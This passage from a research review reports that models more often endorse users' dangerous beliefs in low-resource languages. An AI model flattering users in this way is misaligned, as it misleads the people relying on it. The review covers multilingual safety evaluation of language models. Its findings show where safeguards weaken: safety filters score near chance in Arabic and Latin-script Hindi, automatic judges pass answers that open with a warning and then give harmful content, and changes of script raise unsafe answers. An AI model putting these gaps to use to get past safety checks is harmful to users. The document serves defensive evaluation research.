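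Two automatic judges can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested models in five Indian languages, and a second judge agreed almost perfectly with the first in all of them. Native speakers mostly agreed with the labels too, but the Telugu reviewer rejected 68 of 320. In all 68, the judge had recorded a refusal where the reviewer saw compliance. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the errors may be mostly confined to a few prompts.

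Evaluator models, which score other models' answers, tend to be more lenient in lower-resource languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the same content in 23 languages. On safety prompts, one evaluator scored 23% of English answers above a fixed threshold, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. It still picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so the usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem. This leniency could let unsafe answers go undetected in the languages where models are already weakest.

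Changing the judge may affect comparisons between languages less than it affects the refusal rates themselves. In *PowerBench* (2026), a second judge gave lower refusal rates, but the differences from English stayed in the same direction. People still need to check the judges' labels in each language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

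### Why translated English prompts are not enough

Even a perfect translation of an English benchmark leaves out harms that are specific to other places. Oppong and colleagues paired literal translations into four African languages with localised versions, which native speakers rewrote to fit local life and natural speech while keeping the harmful intent. Comparing the two separates the effect of cultural setting from that of language.

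In all three models, activations for localised Hausa and Twi prompts scored slightly lower along the English refusal direction than activations for literal ones. For Amharic prompts on Qwen2.5, the localised versions scored slightly higher. These differences were small compared with the gap between safe and unsafe English prompts, but activations alone can't show whether models refuse localised prompts less often.

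Results from IndoSafety suggest that local content can affect whether a model refuses. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifier-based repair on this dataset. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flagged but the model still answered, for the whole dataset and for prompts about regional sensitivities.

| Model | All harmful prompts | Regional sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
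| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 49.8% |

The classifier missed a smaller share of the regional prompts than of the full set. The models' activations therefore contained a sign that these prompts were harmful, but Qwen and Llama were less likely to refuse them, even with the added direction. A test built only from translated English prompts would not have shown this.

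The choice of prompts also affects how often a model refuses before any intervention. Gemma refused only 14.9% of the harmful IndoSafety prompts, compared with 70.3% of the PolyRefuse prompts in low-resource languages. Differences in the types of harm may explain much of this gap, since IndoSafety includes misleading information and leaks of private data.

Local law also affects whether a prompt tests malicious use. In the joint exercise by national institutes, annotators judged Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer tested malicious use in that setting. Localised prompts are more realistic, but their results are harder to compare between countries, so a good test needs both localised prompts and prompts that are the same in every country.

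### Other scripts and mixed languages

People often write a language in a script other than its usual one, or mix two languages in a sentence. Ifebi and colleagues found that models fail differently on such text than on plain translations. Changing the script made unsafe answers more common in some languages and less common in others. This effect depended more on the script than on how much text is available in the language. Failures on mixed-language prompts also varied less with the amount of available text than failures on plain translations.

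A model's refusal rate on ordinary Hindi doesn't predict its behaviour on Hindi written in Latin letters. Ifebi's team suggests that a change of script can weaken the representation of harm, and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. But the activation measurements in the paper's figures come from plain translations, so these explanations remain untested.

A model that gives fewer unsafe answers in an unusual script may be more careful, or it may be unable to read the prompt. Measuring how often it refuses harmless requests in that script, and how coherent its answers are, would help distinguish the two. Evaluators also need to check that the altered prompts keep their original meaning. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, which tested mixed-language prompts, only 190 of 300 harmful behaviours passed all the checks.

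### Joint tests by national institutes

Vij and colleagues report a joint exercise by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and translated over 6,000 prompts. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

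On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report doesn't identify which model got which score. Answers in other languages tended to be slightly less safe than answers in English, within about 10 to 15%. On privacy, answers in English did worse than those in several other languages.

An automatic judge disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%), so judge errors are not confined to low-resource languages. The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

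A follow-up, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious tasks and handle benign ones safely, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

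| Model | Pass rates across languages | Mean | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | 33–57% | 46% | About 12 points |
| Smaller, open | 14–35% | 23% | About 10 points |

The last column applies the earlier calculation to nine languages. Chance could account for up to about half of the spread among them. English had an advantage only in the larger model. Many failures on benign tasks were unrelated to safety, because agents often used the tools incorrectly and translators had sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The two automatic judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

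These exercises are much better than tests that use machine-translated prompts and a single automatic judge. But each result comes from one run per language, and the institutes judged only what the models wrote and did. Both models in the first exercise have open weights, so testers could also measure harmfulness scores inside them.

### Safety filters

Many developers add a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developers of HaloGuard, an open multilingual filter, found in early tests that a filter trained only in English misses many harmful requests in translation. They then added translations of the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the filter learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today"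 with high confidence. To correct this, the developers balanced harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, whose developers report coverage of 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which covers 17. The tests used hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a slur to condemn it. An AUC of 0.5 means a model does no better than random guessing.

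| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

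Both filters perform close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. They flag a smaller share of harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language tested, so if evaluators counted only false alarms, Hindi speakers would seem to be treated best. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard does about as badly in these two languages but much worse in most of the others, so the gap between languages is wider in the larger, more capable version.

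The developers built these filters to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the figures probably understate how well the filters do that job. Still, a list of supported languages is weak evidence of accuracy in each one. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests filters on policies for African languages, also found that scores were highest in English and were a misleading guide to performance in other languages.

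### Agreement with dangerous premises

A model can be unsafe without fulfilling a harmful request. If a user mentions a dangerous belief, the model may simply agree with it. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested this tendency in six models and 38 languages. They wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or refused, and compared how likely the model was to produce each. The score of a reply with N tokens is the average log-probability of its tokens:

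S = (1/N) × [ln P(token 1) + … + ln P(token N)].

The model counts as agreeing if the endorsing reply has the higher score. This avoids both a judge and the problem of garbled answers.

Every model favoured the endorsing reply more often in five languages nearly absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B to 36.4 in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. It was no smaller when the topic was safety-critical. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the difference was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

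These figures may measure more than agreement. A model may favour a reply in a language it handles poorly because the wording is more common, regardless of what the user said. Scoring the same two replies after an unrelated prompt would show how much of the preference comes from wording.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outsiders can do most of the test described above on a closed model. They can send matched prompts many times, measure both refusal rates and have native speakers read the answers. With enough models and prompts, they can also separate several influences on the results. Koyejo and colleagues model the chance of a safe answer as

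P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's overall safety, and δ is that model's own advantage or deficit in a given language. β is the prompt's difficulty, γ is the difficulty a language adds for every model, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. The weight α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

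If α is 1, θ is 2 and the other parameters are zero, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. Changing either δ to −1 or γ to 1 alone lowers it to 73%. One model's answers therefore can't show whether the model or the language caused the drop, but comparing many models can. The team's estimates predicted results well even for a language left out of the fitting, with an AUC of 0.875.

None of these quantities shows whether a model recognised the harm. A low δ in Swahili could mean that the harm signal is missing or that it fails to trigger refusal. Outsiders could ask the model, in Swahili, whether each request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did in English. If the model answers yes but still complies with the request, it can probably recognise the harm. But the question itself may lead the model to recognise harm it would otherwise miss.

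Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Open models from the same developer offer some clues about a closed model, but their training may differ. Evaluators can't measure a closed model's harmfulness scores, or test whether raising them restores refusal, unless the developer runs the experiment or gives them access to the activations.
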